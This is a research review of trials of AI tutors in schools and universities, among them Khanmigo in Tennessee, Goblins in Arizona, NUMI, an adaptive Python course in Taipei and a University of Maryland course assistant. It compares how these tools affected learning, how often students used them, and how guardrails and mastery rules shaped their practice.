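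An older experiment did hold the help constant. *Hints*, by Razzaq and Heffernan, compared two versions of a mathematics program used by American pupils aged 12 to 14. One version gave a hint only when a pupil asked, and the other gave one after every error. Each pupil used both versions, on different topics. Scores rose by 14 percentage points with hints on request and by 4 points with automatic hints, an effect of 0.35 SD (95% interval 0.02 to 0.74).

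So letting pupils control when they get help doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. Even pupils who often clicked through to the last hint, which gave the answer, learned more when they could choose. But only 61 pupils completed both versions, the experiment lasted one class period, and the pupils were already used to asking for hints in this program. Razzaq and Heffernan acknowledge that the automatic hints may have confused them. Automatic hints also appear whether a pupil has misunderstood the method or just made a slip, while the chess platform was more selective about when it gave help.

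### Waiting and attempting

Hamsa Bastani recommends limiting the number of help requests or adding a delay, such as 30 seconds before a hint, Knowledge at Wharton reports. The chess experiment tested neither. *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help* (Murray and VanLehn, 2005) tested a short delay. Sixty students solved five calculus problems with a tutoring program. The researchers asked 27 of them to request help only if they really needed it, warned them of a "substantial delay", and made them wait ten seconds for each reply.

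Students with the delay asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times for the others. They didn't learn significantly more. Among the half of students who knew less at the start, those with the delay gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others gained 1.8, but that difference could be due to chance. The program also offered unrequested help about half the times it could, so students who stopped asking still got some. A few worked out that they could make help appear by repeatedly selecting and cancelling a step.

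A delay can therefore cut requests sharply without doing much for learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried deducting points for help instead. In their study, 124 adults solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. In the middle part of the session, some could choose to lose a fraction of a point to see where one object went. They asked 6.7 times on average when the deduction was small and 3.3 times when it was nearly twice as large, although the difference could be due to chance.

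Wu and colleagues found that the number of help requests didn't predict how much people improved, after accounting for their initial skill and how long they worked alone before asking. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more. This fits the idea that students should think before they get help, but people chose how long to work alone, and those who persisted may have been better learners anyway. People for whom help had been easy to get were slower afterwards, but the researchers found no difference in accuracy between the groups.

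A waiting time is also a poor substitute for an attempt. Under the English standards, students should make a genuine attempt before they get a full solution. The Berlin result isn't good evidence against that rule, because the students who waited there didn't have to attempt anything. The tutor would have appeared at the same moment whether they had understood every page or stared at the first one for ten minutes.

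Suppose a student doesn't know the term "budget line", which appears in the first paragraph of a chapter. If the tutor delays help for ten minutes, she has to read on without understanding it. If the tutor instead requires an attempt, it could ask her what she thinks the line shows and then explain it, all within a minute. A student who already understands the chapter might need neither rule. The effect of either rule on learning depends on what the student does before help arrives, which a timer can't measure.

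The chess experiment comes closer to testing the effect of requiring an attempt before help. Players who could press a button to see the best move learned much less than players who had to choose a move before the platform showed them the best one. But the players without the button couldn't ask for the solution even after trying, so the result doesn't show that help on request is harmless once a student has made an attempt.

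A mathematics experiment by Kumar and colleagues compared trying problems first with seeing the answers first. People learned most when they attempted practice problems before reading a chatbot's explanation, according to Zhi and colleagues and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields. This directly supports trying first, but it doesn't show that requiring an attempt is better than letting students decide, since some would try first anyway.

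The chess platform could test that with a third group, whose button would work only after they entered their intended move. Some players would probably enter any legal move to unlock the answer. If the group still learned more than players with the ordinary button, the requirement would be worth the inconvenience. For now, the best default is probably to explain terms and ideas as soon as a student asks, and to require an attempt only before showing the solution to a problem she is supposed to solve.

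## Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools

Khanmigo, an AI tutor made by the American nonprofit Khan Academy, originally waited for students to start a conversation, so it could help them only if they asked. In a two-year trial in Tennessee, most students rarely did.

Khan Academy, whose website has lessons and practice exercises, added the AI tutor Khanmigo in March 2023, using GPT-4. That year its founder, Sal Khan, predicted that AI would give every student an "amazing personal tutor". Three years later he called Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students, according to the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

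For most of the trial, Khanmigo was a chat icon beside each exercise and did nothing until a student clicked the icon or a suggested prompt such as "Help me check my answer". It replied with hints and questions about the problem on her screen, and Khan Academy had set it up not to give answers. If she asked for help with a number line, for example, Khanmigo might ask what she noticed about the points on the line.

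*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

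Strong causal evidence on AI in schools is rare. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 papers, only 20 of which had such evidence. None of the 20 came from American schools.

### Small gains in mathematics

The district tests all its students in mathematics each term. This table compares students in the Khan Academy grades with students in the other grades. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

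| School year | Average practice on Khan Academy | Gain in test scores (95% interval) | Implied gain for a full year of participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.7 hours | 0.02 SD (−0.05 to 0.09) | 0.02 SD |
| 2025–26 | 10.8 hours | 0.08 SD (0.00 to 0.17) | 0.14 SD |
| Both years combined | – | 0.06 SD (−0.01 to 0.13) | 0.09 SD |

The programme probably helped a little, but the evidence is borderline. The gain was larger in the second year, when students practised more, although the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. Good human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but often costs several thousand dollars per student. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15, so even a gain of 0.06 SD could be worth having.

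The figure of 0.14 SD is the estimated effect of a full year in the sessions. Students left remedial sessions once they had caught up, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of the students who had improved most. By the last term, about 40% of the students in the analysis no longer attended. Oreopoulos and Low therefore divided the second year's gain by the share of time students had spent in the programme, about 60%. If students keep benefiting after they leave, this calculation overstates the gain.

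In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers the 0.14 figure and describes it as the gain among students who stayed all year. But the figure comes from the division, not from a separate comparison of those students. He is right that the trial compared Khan Academy mostly with other software, so the benefit over no software might be larger.

### Practice and tutoring

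No group in the trial had Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the test scores alone can't show how much the tutor contributed. Oreopoulos and Low think the gains came mainly from practising on the platform.

One reason is that students could be expected to gain about this much from practice without the tutor. An earlier study of Khan Academy by Eames and colleagues, which used the same test, estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, and 0.0086 SD in the classes that used the time most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the actual gain that year was 0.08 SD.

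Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gained less per hour, yet the Tennessee students, who were all behind, gained more per hour than the earlier average. Oreopoulos and Low attribute this to well-supervised practice, but help from Khanmigo could also have contributed.

Among students who had Khan Academy, those who mastered more skills each week improved more on the test. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo also improved slightly more, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered. This is limited evidence that Khanmigo didn't help, because if it helped students master skills, accounting for those skills would hide that benefit.

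The most persuasive reason is that students rarely used the tutor. The researchers matched 563 students' messages from the second year with records of their exercises. Of these students, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days she practised. She messaged it in 14% of her exercise sessions and in 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. However, about a tenth of students messaged it in at least half of their sessions with a mistake.

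The researchers also sorted the messages by type, partly with a language model. They slightly reworded the examples to protect students' privacy.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
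| Little effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The 14.5% probably understates how often students were thinking about mathematics. In the first example, Khanmigo had asked how the student got 48, so "6 x 8" was a good explanation. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that students are likely to give short answers when a tutor asks them questions. Still, students seldom asked their own questions.

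### Help avoidance

Most of the Tennessee students used Khanmigo too little for over-reliance to be their main problem. They made mistakes and carried on without asking about them, which looks much more like help avoidance.

Some of the mistakes, though, were probably slips that students could correct themselves. Students could also have asked the teacher in the room, which Khanmigo's records would not show. So although the 17% figure is good evidence that students rarely used the tutor, it exaggerates how often they went without help they needed.

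Khan compares the original Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over. "Some will; most won't," he told the education news site Chalkbeat in an interview that the Miami Herald reprinted. Khan Academy's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, added that students aren't good at asking questions. Both problems are likely to be worse among students who are already behind.

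A ban on giving answers does not prompt such students to ask questions, and it might discourage some of them. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo, found that students were frustrated when it made mistakes and when it wouldn't give the answer. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the Tennessee students largely stopped using it after it refused to give them answers.

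The trial offers little evidence that students gave up on Khanmigo because it refused to give answers. Among students still in the remedial sessions, average use held steady at about 2.6 chats a week from autumn to spring of the second year, while practice time rose. Some students may have given up despite the steady average, but only a comparison with a version that gave answers could show whether refusals were the reason. Giving answers might well increase use, but it lowered exam scores in the Turkish trial.

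A company that looks only for over-reliance could mistake an ignored tutor for a good one. Under England's standards, for instance, companies should report how often students ask a product to do their work. A student who never opens the tutor adds nothing to that count, and neither does one who uses it well. To tell them apart, a platform could also report how often students get several questions in a row wrong without seeking help.

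Use of other optional tutors has also been low. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* describes two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary school students. Their schools set aside time for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among students who were supposed to work with the tutor alone, just over 60% in one district and 53% in the other ever logged on. Across all students, average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other.

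Low use also makes it hard to learn whether a tutor works. Carly Robinson, who worked on the reading trials, said her team "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out", according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). The Tennessee trial has the same limitation. It is fairly strong evidence against expecting much from a tutor that students have to seek out, but it provides little evidence of how much a student would learn if she talked to Khanmigo after every mistake.

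### A tutor that starts the conversation

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that the chat opened automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, including after mistakes, or in how many messages they sent once they had started. This suggests that the extra click to open the chat had not been the main obstacle to using the tutor.

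This was a simple before-and-after comparison, and many students had already had months to get used to ignoring Khanmigo. But the result makes sense, because a student with the chat window open still has to decide she needs help and work out what to type.

Khan Academy has since made a larger change, rebuilding both its platform and Khanmigo. It decided to do this in January 2025, according to its *Built in the Open*, and piloted the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts during the 2025–26 school year. It planned to give the new version to all its partner districts that summer, after the Tennessee trial had ended.

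If a student asks the new Khanmigo for help before trying a problem, it gives her encouragement and a small hint. If she gets the problem wrong, it appears automatically and offers to work through it with her. It also prompts students to explain how they reached an answer. Khan writes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that students no longer have to recognise that they need help and know how to ask for it. They can still ignore the tutor, and schools can turn it off.

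The redesign also relaxes the original ban on giving answers, which Khan Academy decided "needed more nuance". The new approach resembles England's attempt rule and has the same weakness, since a student can get the fuller help by typing any wrong number.

Barshay reports that Khan also plans to give students credit for using the tutor after a mistake. If a student redid the problem with Khanmigo's help, it would count towards her five correct answers. One Tennessee student had demanded the answer because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again", and credit would give such a student a reason to try again. But a student would also lose less by guessing carelessly. The platform could discourage such guessing by giving credit only after she solved a similar problem alone.

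Khan Academy doesn't seem to have published figures on whether the redesign gets more students to use Khanmigo. Its published tests concern students who were already talking to it. Khan Academy ran about 20 such tests between October 2025 and April 2026, many of which measured whether a student got the next problem on the same skill right without help. Telling Khanmigo which recent problems a student had got right and wrong improved this measure by 3.4%. Having it offer a quick review of earlier skills the student hadn't mastered improved it by 2.7%.

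In another test, the developers stopped the component that checks Khanmigo's mathematics from working out steps a student hadn't reached yet, and Khanmigo gave away the answer half as often. This may be more reliable than telling a chatbot to keep the solution secret. But all these changes help only students who use the tutor, and success on the next problem a few minutes later may not last.

A tutor that starts the conversation could still work better than one that responds only when a student asks for help. Chalkbeat reports that NUMI, which Oreopoulos and colleagues tested in the same district, also has a chatbot that appears unprompted.

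### Goblins in Arizona

Students in Deer Valley, Arizona, seem to have taken more readily to Goblins, a math practice website with an AI tutor. About 6,000 middle school students had access to it in 2025–26. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). As a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

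Teachers chose and assigned the problems, so students didn't have to decide what to work on. The tutor could type, draw on a shared whiteboard or speak through a cartoon version of the student's teacher, in eight languages, including English and Spanish. Goblins' *The AI math tutor that teaches like you do* describes a tutor that follows a student's written work stroke by stroke and listens to her reasoning, so it can respond to a wrong step before she asks a question. Jing Liu, who studied Goblins, suspects that the spoken conversation attracted students, but the study didn't test which feature mattered.

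Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, equates this to about three extra months of learning. But the study did not randomly assign students to solve more problems. Researchers can match students on what schools record, such as earlier test scores, but motivation is much harder to match. A student who is often absent would solve fewer problems and miss more lessons, so she might score lower even if Goblins had no effect.

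Teachers' choices add to the uncertainty. Some assigned Goblins to whole classes and others skipped it. Those who used it regularly may have taught better in other ways, which would make Goblins look more effective than it was. The results could also understate its effect, because the plan was to use it particularly with struggling students. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

Two problems a week is also a low threshold. Only 6% of the Deer Valley students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, while the Tennessee students averaged half an hour a week on Khan Academy, partly because they had compulsory sessions. The Tennessee students were practising but rarely talked to the tutor. The Deer Valley figures measure problems solved, so we can't tell from them whether students there asked for help any more often.

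## Changing the practice around the chatbot

Most students in the Tennessee trial rarely asked Khanmigo for help, even after a mistake. A designer could respond by improving the chatbot or changing the practice around it, such as by releasing an assignment one step at a time. Two large trials tested other changes to the practice. One, in the same Tennessee district, required students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The other, in a Python course in Taipei, used an algorithm to choose each student's next problem.

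### What happens after a mistake

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, describe NUMI, a website they built for middle school mathematics. It has short videos, practice questions and worked solutions. In late March 2026, almost 7,000 students in 20 schools used it for one class period of about 50 minutes. A week later, 6,327 of them took a four-question test.

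The researchers randomly gave half of the students an AI tutor beside the exercises, while the other half used the same website without it. Separately, they randomly assigned half of the students to a *mastery rule*, which required them to watch at least a minute of the video and then answer three questions in a row correctly before going on to the next part. The others could skip the video and leave an exercise once they had tried a question.

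Suppose a student is asked how many 1/8-litre cups she can fill from 3/4 of a litre. The answer is 6, but she multiplies the fractions and gets 3/32. Her group determines what happens next.

| | No mastery rule | Mastery rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI tutor** | She sees the worked solution. She can study it, try another question or leave the exercise. | She sees the worked solution, and her count of correct answers goes back to zero. She has to keep going until she gets three in a row. |
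| **AI tutor** | The tutor takes her through the solution with questions. She can then try another question or leave. | The tutor takes her through the solution with questions, and her count goes back to zero. She has to keep going until she gets three in a row. |

In this walkthrough, the tutor first names the student's likely error, here multiplying when she should divide. It describes how to approach the first step but doesn't do the calculation, then asks her a short question about the step. It does the same for each later step, though she can skip ahead. After further mistakes, the website alternates between a walkthrough and the worked solution alone, and she can click on any step of the solution for an explanation.

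Students with the tutor could also press "Help me get started" before answering. The tutor then offered two possible first steps, one of them a common mistake, and asked which was right. The button disappeared until they had tried two more questions.

Students therefore got help after a mistake without having to ask. Those with both the tutor and the mastery rule had an average of 2.3 walkthroughs and pressed the button twice, and 42% typed at least one message about the mathematics.

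### Three correct answers in a row

*NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the analysis plan for the trial, explains that the mastery rule is meant to give students a reason to study the tutor's explanations. A student who can skip ahead after a mistake has little reason to do so. If she needs three correct answers in a row, copying the solution to a question she got wrong doesn't help, because she still needs the method to solve the next three.

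The mastery rule works only if a student can't get the answers before she responds. NUMI's tutor never gives the final answer, and the students were in class with a teacher. At home, a student could paste three questions into ChatGPT and pass. The rule therefore can't replace a guardrail.

A student can also pass by persistence. If she gets each question right with probability p, the average number of questions she needs to get three in a row is

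(1 − p³) ÷ (p³ × (1 − p)).

Replacing the 3s with 5s gives the average for five in a row, a stricter rule that Oreopoulos and colleagues also consider.

| Chance of getting each question right | Questions needed for three in a row | Questions needed for five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 62 |
| 70% | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 6.9 |

Requiring three correct answers in a row lets students who know the method move on quickly and keeps the others practising. But a student who is right only half the time still has about an even chance of getting three in a row within her first ten questions. Requiring five in a row would let fewer students through by luck, but some would spend the whole lesson on one exercise.

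### More practice but no better scores

This table shows what each group did on the first of the two exercises, calculated from the estimates of Oreopoulos and colleagues.

| Group | Questions tried | Correct answers | Got three in a row | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.2 | 2.2 | 30% | 9.0 |
| Mastery rule only | 9.8 | 3.5 | 58% | 15.7 |
| AI tutor only | 4.2 | 2.1 | 28% | 10.6 |
| Both | 6.9 | 3.2 | 57% | 16.9 |

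Among students without the tutor, the mastery rule increased practice by 4.62 questions and raised the share who answered three in a row correctly by 28.7 percentage points. But students under the rule gave only 1.23 more correct answers, so they got most of the extra questions wrong.

Much of the rise in streaks could have come from students answering more questions. A student who is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting three in a row right in five questions and a 51% chance in ten, with no change in understanding. That increase is close to the actual rise, but the comparison is rough because real students differ in skill.

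A week later, each student took a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that only other students had practised, so the researchers could compare each student's scores on the two topics.

| Group | Practised topic | Other topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39% | 34% | 5 points |
| Mastery rule only | 37% | 32% | 5 points |
| AI tutor only | 37% | 32% | 5 points |
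| Both | 39% | 33% | 6 points |

Practice helped a little in every group, but the mastery rule added no clear benefit. Among students without the tutor, the rule's estimated effect on the difference between topics was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 3. The rule also took time from later work. Of the students who had to follow it, 44% never tried the harder second exercise, compared with 22% of the others.

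The result is better evidence against treating a streak as proof of learning than against mastery learning in general. It comes from one 50-minute session, and older studies of mastery programmes found gains on average. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest mixing question types, asking for brief explanations, or checking again after a delay before declaring a topic mastered. A delayed check seems the most promising, because it measures whether the student still knows the method.

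### Slower work and better recovery

The AI tutor slowed students down. Without the mastery rule, students who had the tutor tried about one fewer question than those who didn't, and spent 1.64 minutes longer on the first exercise. With the rule, they tried almost three fewer questions.

The extra time seems to have improved what students did after a mistake. These figures are for students who had to follow the mastery rule.

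| After a mistake | Without the tutor | With the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer was correct | 32% | 40% |
| Attempts until the next correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |

The comparison isn't fully random, because it includes only mistakes, and the hint button had already prevented some of those. On the first question, before students had seen any walkthrough, 55% of those with the tutor answered wrong, against 64% of those without it. The students who still made mistakes with the tutor may have been weaker than those who made mistakes without it, which would make the tutor look less helpful than it was.

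Some of the recovery could also be due to the hint button, which students could press on the next question. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that the button accounts for most of the tutor's advantage after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second, students with the tutor were 9.4 points more likely to get the third right, and 5.9 points of that advantage remained under the researchers' most cautious assumptions. So the walkthroughs themselves probably helped.

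Recovering on the next question didn't always lead to a streak. After their first mistake, 57% of students with the tutor got three questions in a row right, compared with 62% of those without it. They may have run out of time.

### A small gain a week later

Among students who had to follow the mastery rule, those with the tutor correctly answered the test question that matched the first exercise 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% for those without it. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, or about 0.07 SD, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 6.5 points (p = 0.065). The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, so the students with the tutor weren't just better at tests.

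Students showed no clear gain on the question that matched the harder second exercise. Many of them never reached that exercise, so this result is weak evidence about whether the tutor can help with harder material.

The gain on the first exercise is also less impressive next to the main outcome in the trial's analysis plan, which combined both exercises and subtracted the score on the unpractised topic. By that measure, the tutor's advantage under the mastery rule was only 1.3 points per question, with an interval from about −2 to 4.6.

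Students with both the tutor and the mastery rule also scored no higher on the practised topic than students who used the plain website with neither. The tutor's gain appears only in comparison with students who had the mastery rule alone, who did slightly worse than those using the plain website. All these differences could be due to chance, but this trial gives a school that already has decent practice software little reason to expect better scores from adding both.

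Oreopoulos and colleagues report that the gain was 5.9 points on the topics they class as more difficult and zero on the easier ones. These labels are doubtful, because students without the tutor scored 44% on the "more difficult" topics and only 30% on the "easier" ones. That makes it hard to interpret the result as a sign that students need a tutor most when they are stuck.

### A Python course with a different order of problems

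The Taipei trial changed the problems rather than the tutor, which was the same for every student. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, a five-month Python course in ten high schools in the first half of 2025. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and had the sample solution to each problem, but was instructed not to give direct answers or full code. In each of ten modules, students watched a lecture and then usually did 15 problems. They had to solve each problem before they could see the next, and could submit as many attempts as they liked. The platform blocked copy and paste. Students who finished the homework and passed the exam earned a government-endorsed certificate that they could use in college applications.

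The researchers randomly assigned half of the students to a fixed order of problems, from easy to very hard. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. In every module, both groups had to do at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems.

### How the algorithm chose a problem

The algorithm tried to keep each student on problems that were challenging but within her reach. It worked in five steps:

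1. **Extract signals.** A language model compares successive versions of a student's code and counts *meaningful attempts*, which change the logic of the program and don't just fix a typo. It also rates her chats with the tutor from 1 to 10. Questions about a concept score high, and requests for the answer score low.
2. **Make a first guess.** At the start of a module, a statistical model predicts whether she will learn quickly or slowly. It uses the two signals along with how long earlier problems took her and how hard they were. For the first modules, the team trained this model on data from a pilot course.
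3. **Describe her state.** The algorithm describes a student with three numbers: how many attempts she needs at first, how many she would still need after a lot of practice, and how fast she gets from one to the other. It can't observe these numbers, so it keeps a list of possible combinations and gives each a probability.
4. **Update the estimate.** After each problem, it compares her meaningful attempts with the number that each combination predicts. If she needed nine and a fast learner would have needed four, it becomes more confident that she is a slow learner.
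5. **Choose the next problem.** It simulates the next ten problems 50 times for each of four difficulty levels, then picks the level that should keep her best matched to the problems.

The chat ratings affect only the first guess in each module. After that, the algorithm relies on her attempts.

It also needs a rule for how practice changes a student. Let E be the number of attempts she currently needs on a standard problem, F the number she would need after a lot of practice, and s her learning speed. After a problem of difficulty d, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, the algorithm assumes that

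new E = F + (E − F) × e^(−s × (1.2 + d)).

Each problem closes part of the gap between E and F, and harder problems close more of it. The researchers also decided by hand which difficulty suits each student. A student should get easy problems while more than 60% of her original gap remains, medium ones until 40% remains, hard ones until 20% remains, and very hard ones after that.

Suppose two students each need 6 attempts at first and would eventually need 2, but one learns three times as fast as the other. If the algorithm knew this exactly, it would give them the following problems.

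| Difficulty | Faster student (s = 0.3) | Slower student (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Problems 1 and 2 | Problems 1 to 5 |
| Medium | Problem 3 | Problems 6 and 7 |
| Hard | Problem 4 | Problems 8 and 9 |
| Very hard | From problem 5 | From problem 10 |

With a fixed order, both students would move up at the same time, whether or not they were ready.

### Exam scores and who gained

The course ended with a two-hour handwritten exam, taken without digital devices. Students whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 SD higher than students who got theirs in the fixed order (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28). The difference was about 3.5 points out of 100, and the fixed-order group averaged 32. Chung and colleagues say the gain could equal six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion depends on how much students learn in a year in other subjects and countries.

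The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. As planned before the trial, the researchers left out 94 who didn't take the exam and 29 flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 final-year students because the algorithm had started a month late for them, in a shortened course. This exclusion was sensible but wasn't in the original plan. With those students included, the gain falls to between 0.11 and 0.12 SD and is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

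Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, though the difference between the groups is uncertain (p = 0.066). The estimated gain was also larger in less selective schools, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### More engagement or harder problems

Students with the algorithm spent longer on the platform and made about 77 more attempts in total. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, so the gain didn't come from completing more of them. Chung and colleagues used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The extra time accounted for the whole gain, and so did the extra attempts when analysed separately. They conclude that the algorithm worked by keeping students engaged.

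The algorithm also seems to have changed how students used the tutor. Their chats got higher ratings, meaning they more often asked for explanations or worked through errors and less often just asked for the answer. The tutor and its guardrails were the same for everyone, so this is evidence that changing the problems can reduce requests for just the answer. But a language model rated the chats, and students may have had more to ask about when the problems were harder.

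Harder problems might also explain the extra time. Students with the algorithm got somewhat harder problems on average, and these take more time and attempts even if the student is no more interested in them. Keen students also tend to work longer and score higher whatever problems they get, which would make time look more important than it is. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately strong unmeasured factor of this kind could account for the mediation result.

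The researchers tried to rule out the idea that harder problems are simply better by using the pilot, which had randomly assigned the difficulty of each student's problems. Difficulty had no clear effect overall, and harder problems seemed to help only students who already knew some Python. Beginners gained in the main trial, which doesn't fit the idea that harder problems explain the benefit. But the pilot analysis had only 28 students, so it could have missed a large effect of difficulty.

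The team's own simulations make the idea plausible, because in them the algorithm mostly gave everyone harder problems sooner and varied them little between students. On the scale from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, problems averaged 2.76 for simulated fast learners and 2.68 for slow learners, compared with 0.8 in the fixed order. The trial may have been different, since real students had to do a minimum number of problems at each of the three higher levels. A third group, given a harder order that was the same for everyone, would have shown how much personalizing the problems added.

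It is also unclear how much the algorithm gained from analysing chats. In the simulations, removing the language model's signals from the first guess only reduced the algorithm's average score for matching problems to students from 0.942 to 0.935, where 1 is perfect. Counting meaningful attempts may matter more, since that count explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for a simple count of submissions. A platform that can't analyse chats might therefore do nearly as well with students' code alone.

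### A tutor against none, or the same tutor with different problems

The two trials answer different questions, because they kept different things the same.

| | NUMI | Taipei |
|---|---|---|
| What differed between groups | AI tutor or none; mastery rule or none | Order and difficulty of problems |
| What every student had | Videos, questions and worked solutions | Lectures and an answer-withholding tutor |
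| Length | One class period | Five months |
| Test | Four questions a week later | Two-hour exam at the end of the course |
| Main result | Perhaps 3 points from the tutor on one question, under the mastery rule; no clear gain from the rule alone | 0.15 SD from the algorithm's choice of problems |

The NUMI results suggest that adding an AI tutor to ordinary practice software may help a little. The Taipei trial can't test this because every student had the tutor, so its 0.15 SD result doesn't measure the benefit of having one.

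The larger gain in Taipei doesn't show that choosing problems well matters more than tutoring, because students there had five months to benefit and a certificate to work for, while NUMI's students had less than an hour. Over a term, the NUMI students' better recovery from mistakes might produce a larger gain, or they might learn to click through the walkthroughs.

The chatbots in both trials had guardrails against giving answers, which made copying difficult, so neither trial measured how much over-reliance a mastery rule or a better choice of problems would prevent. A more useful trial for schools whose students also use ChatGPT would assign the same homework in two different orders, let students use any chatbot, and compare their scores on an unassisted test. If well-matched problems make students less inclined to ask for answers, as the Taipei chats suggest, the benefit should appear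 even where nobody can enforce a guardrail.

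## A course assistant at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland added a chatbot to ordinary courses and let students decide whether to use it, whereas in the NUMI and Taipei trials the chatbot was part of a set exercise. In a randomised trial in autumn 2025, grades and online participation were lower in the courses that got the chatbot, although few students opened it.

The Virtual Study Assistant runs on GPT-4o inside each course's website, where students also find readings, join discussions and take quizzes. Instructors choose which slides, documents and lecture transcripts it can use. By default, it is in direct-instruction mode and answers students' questions, but instructors can switch it to tutoring mode, in which it guides students towards the answer.

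### Answers drawn from the course

When a student asks a question, software finds the best-matching passages in the course materials and adds them to the prompt. The language model then writes its answer from those passages. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

*Your Favorite Prof—Backed by a Bot?*, a Maryland Today article about the university's course-specific chatbots, mentions a common confusion in accounting. Beginners expect a debit to shrink an account, but it can increase one. If a student asks why, the software might find the lecture where her instructor explained it, and the model could answer in the instructor's terms.

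Retrieval should make answers more accurate and keep them consistent with the course, but it does nothing to reduce over-reliance, because a student can copy an accurate answer as easily as a wrong one. If the course materials include a worked problem like one in her homework, retrieval might even help the chatbot do the homework for her. Purdue's PeteChat also draws on course materials, but it needs a separate rule to withhold solutions to current assignments.

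### Lower grades and less activity

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly assigned the assistant to some instructors in each group. Barshay reports that 15 of the 30 received it. Jing Liu, the lead author, also studied Goblins in Arizona.

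These are the differences between courses with and without the assistant, counting only groups whose instructors taught sections of the same course.

| Measure | Difference with the assistant |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Views of course pages | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD |
| Recorded participation, such as quizzes, discussion posts and assignments | −0.90 SD |

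When the researchers included every course, activity fell by similar amounts, but grades fell less, by about 0.27 SD. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, seems to be a later version of the paper and reports a fall in grades of 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10% level. Homework scores did not improve in either sample.

The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, as among other students. Differences between instructors are less likely to distort this comparison, because a strict instructor usually marks down both groups. But strict marking could still hurt struggling students more. The researchers also found little evidence that the assistant's effects differed between other groups.

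### What students asked

Only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session, so roughly 9% of all students with the assistant came back to it. Most of the use was in one or two science or engineering courses, and use rose around exams.

In *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer L O L G O P (2026) gives the paper's breakdown of 3,460 requests.

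| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Information, explanations or solutions | 73.8% |
| Practice and test preparation | 11.3% |
| Finding things in the course, or logistics | 7.6% |
| Other or unclear | 6.6% |
| Feedback on the student's own work | 0.7% |

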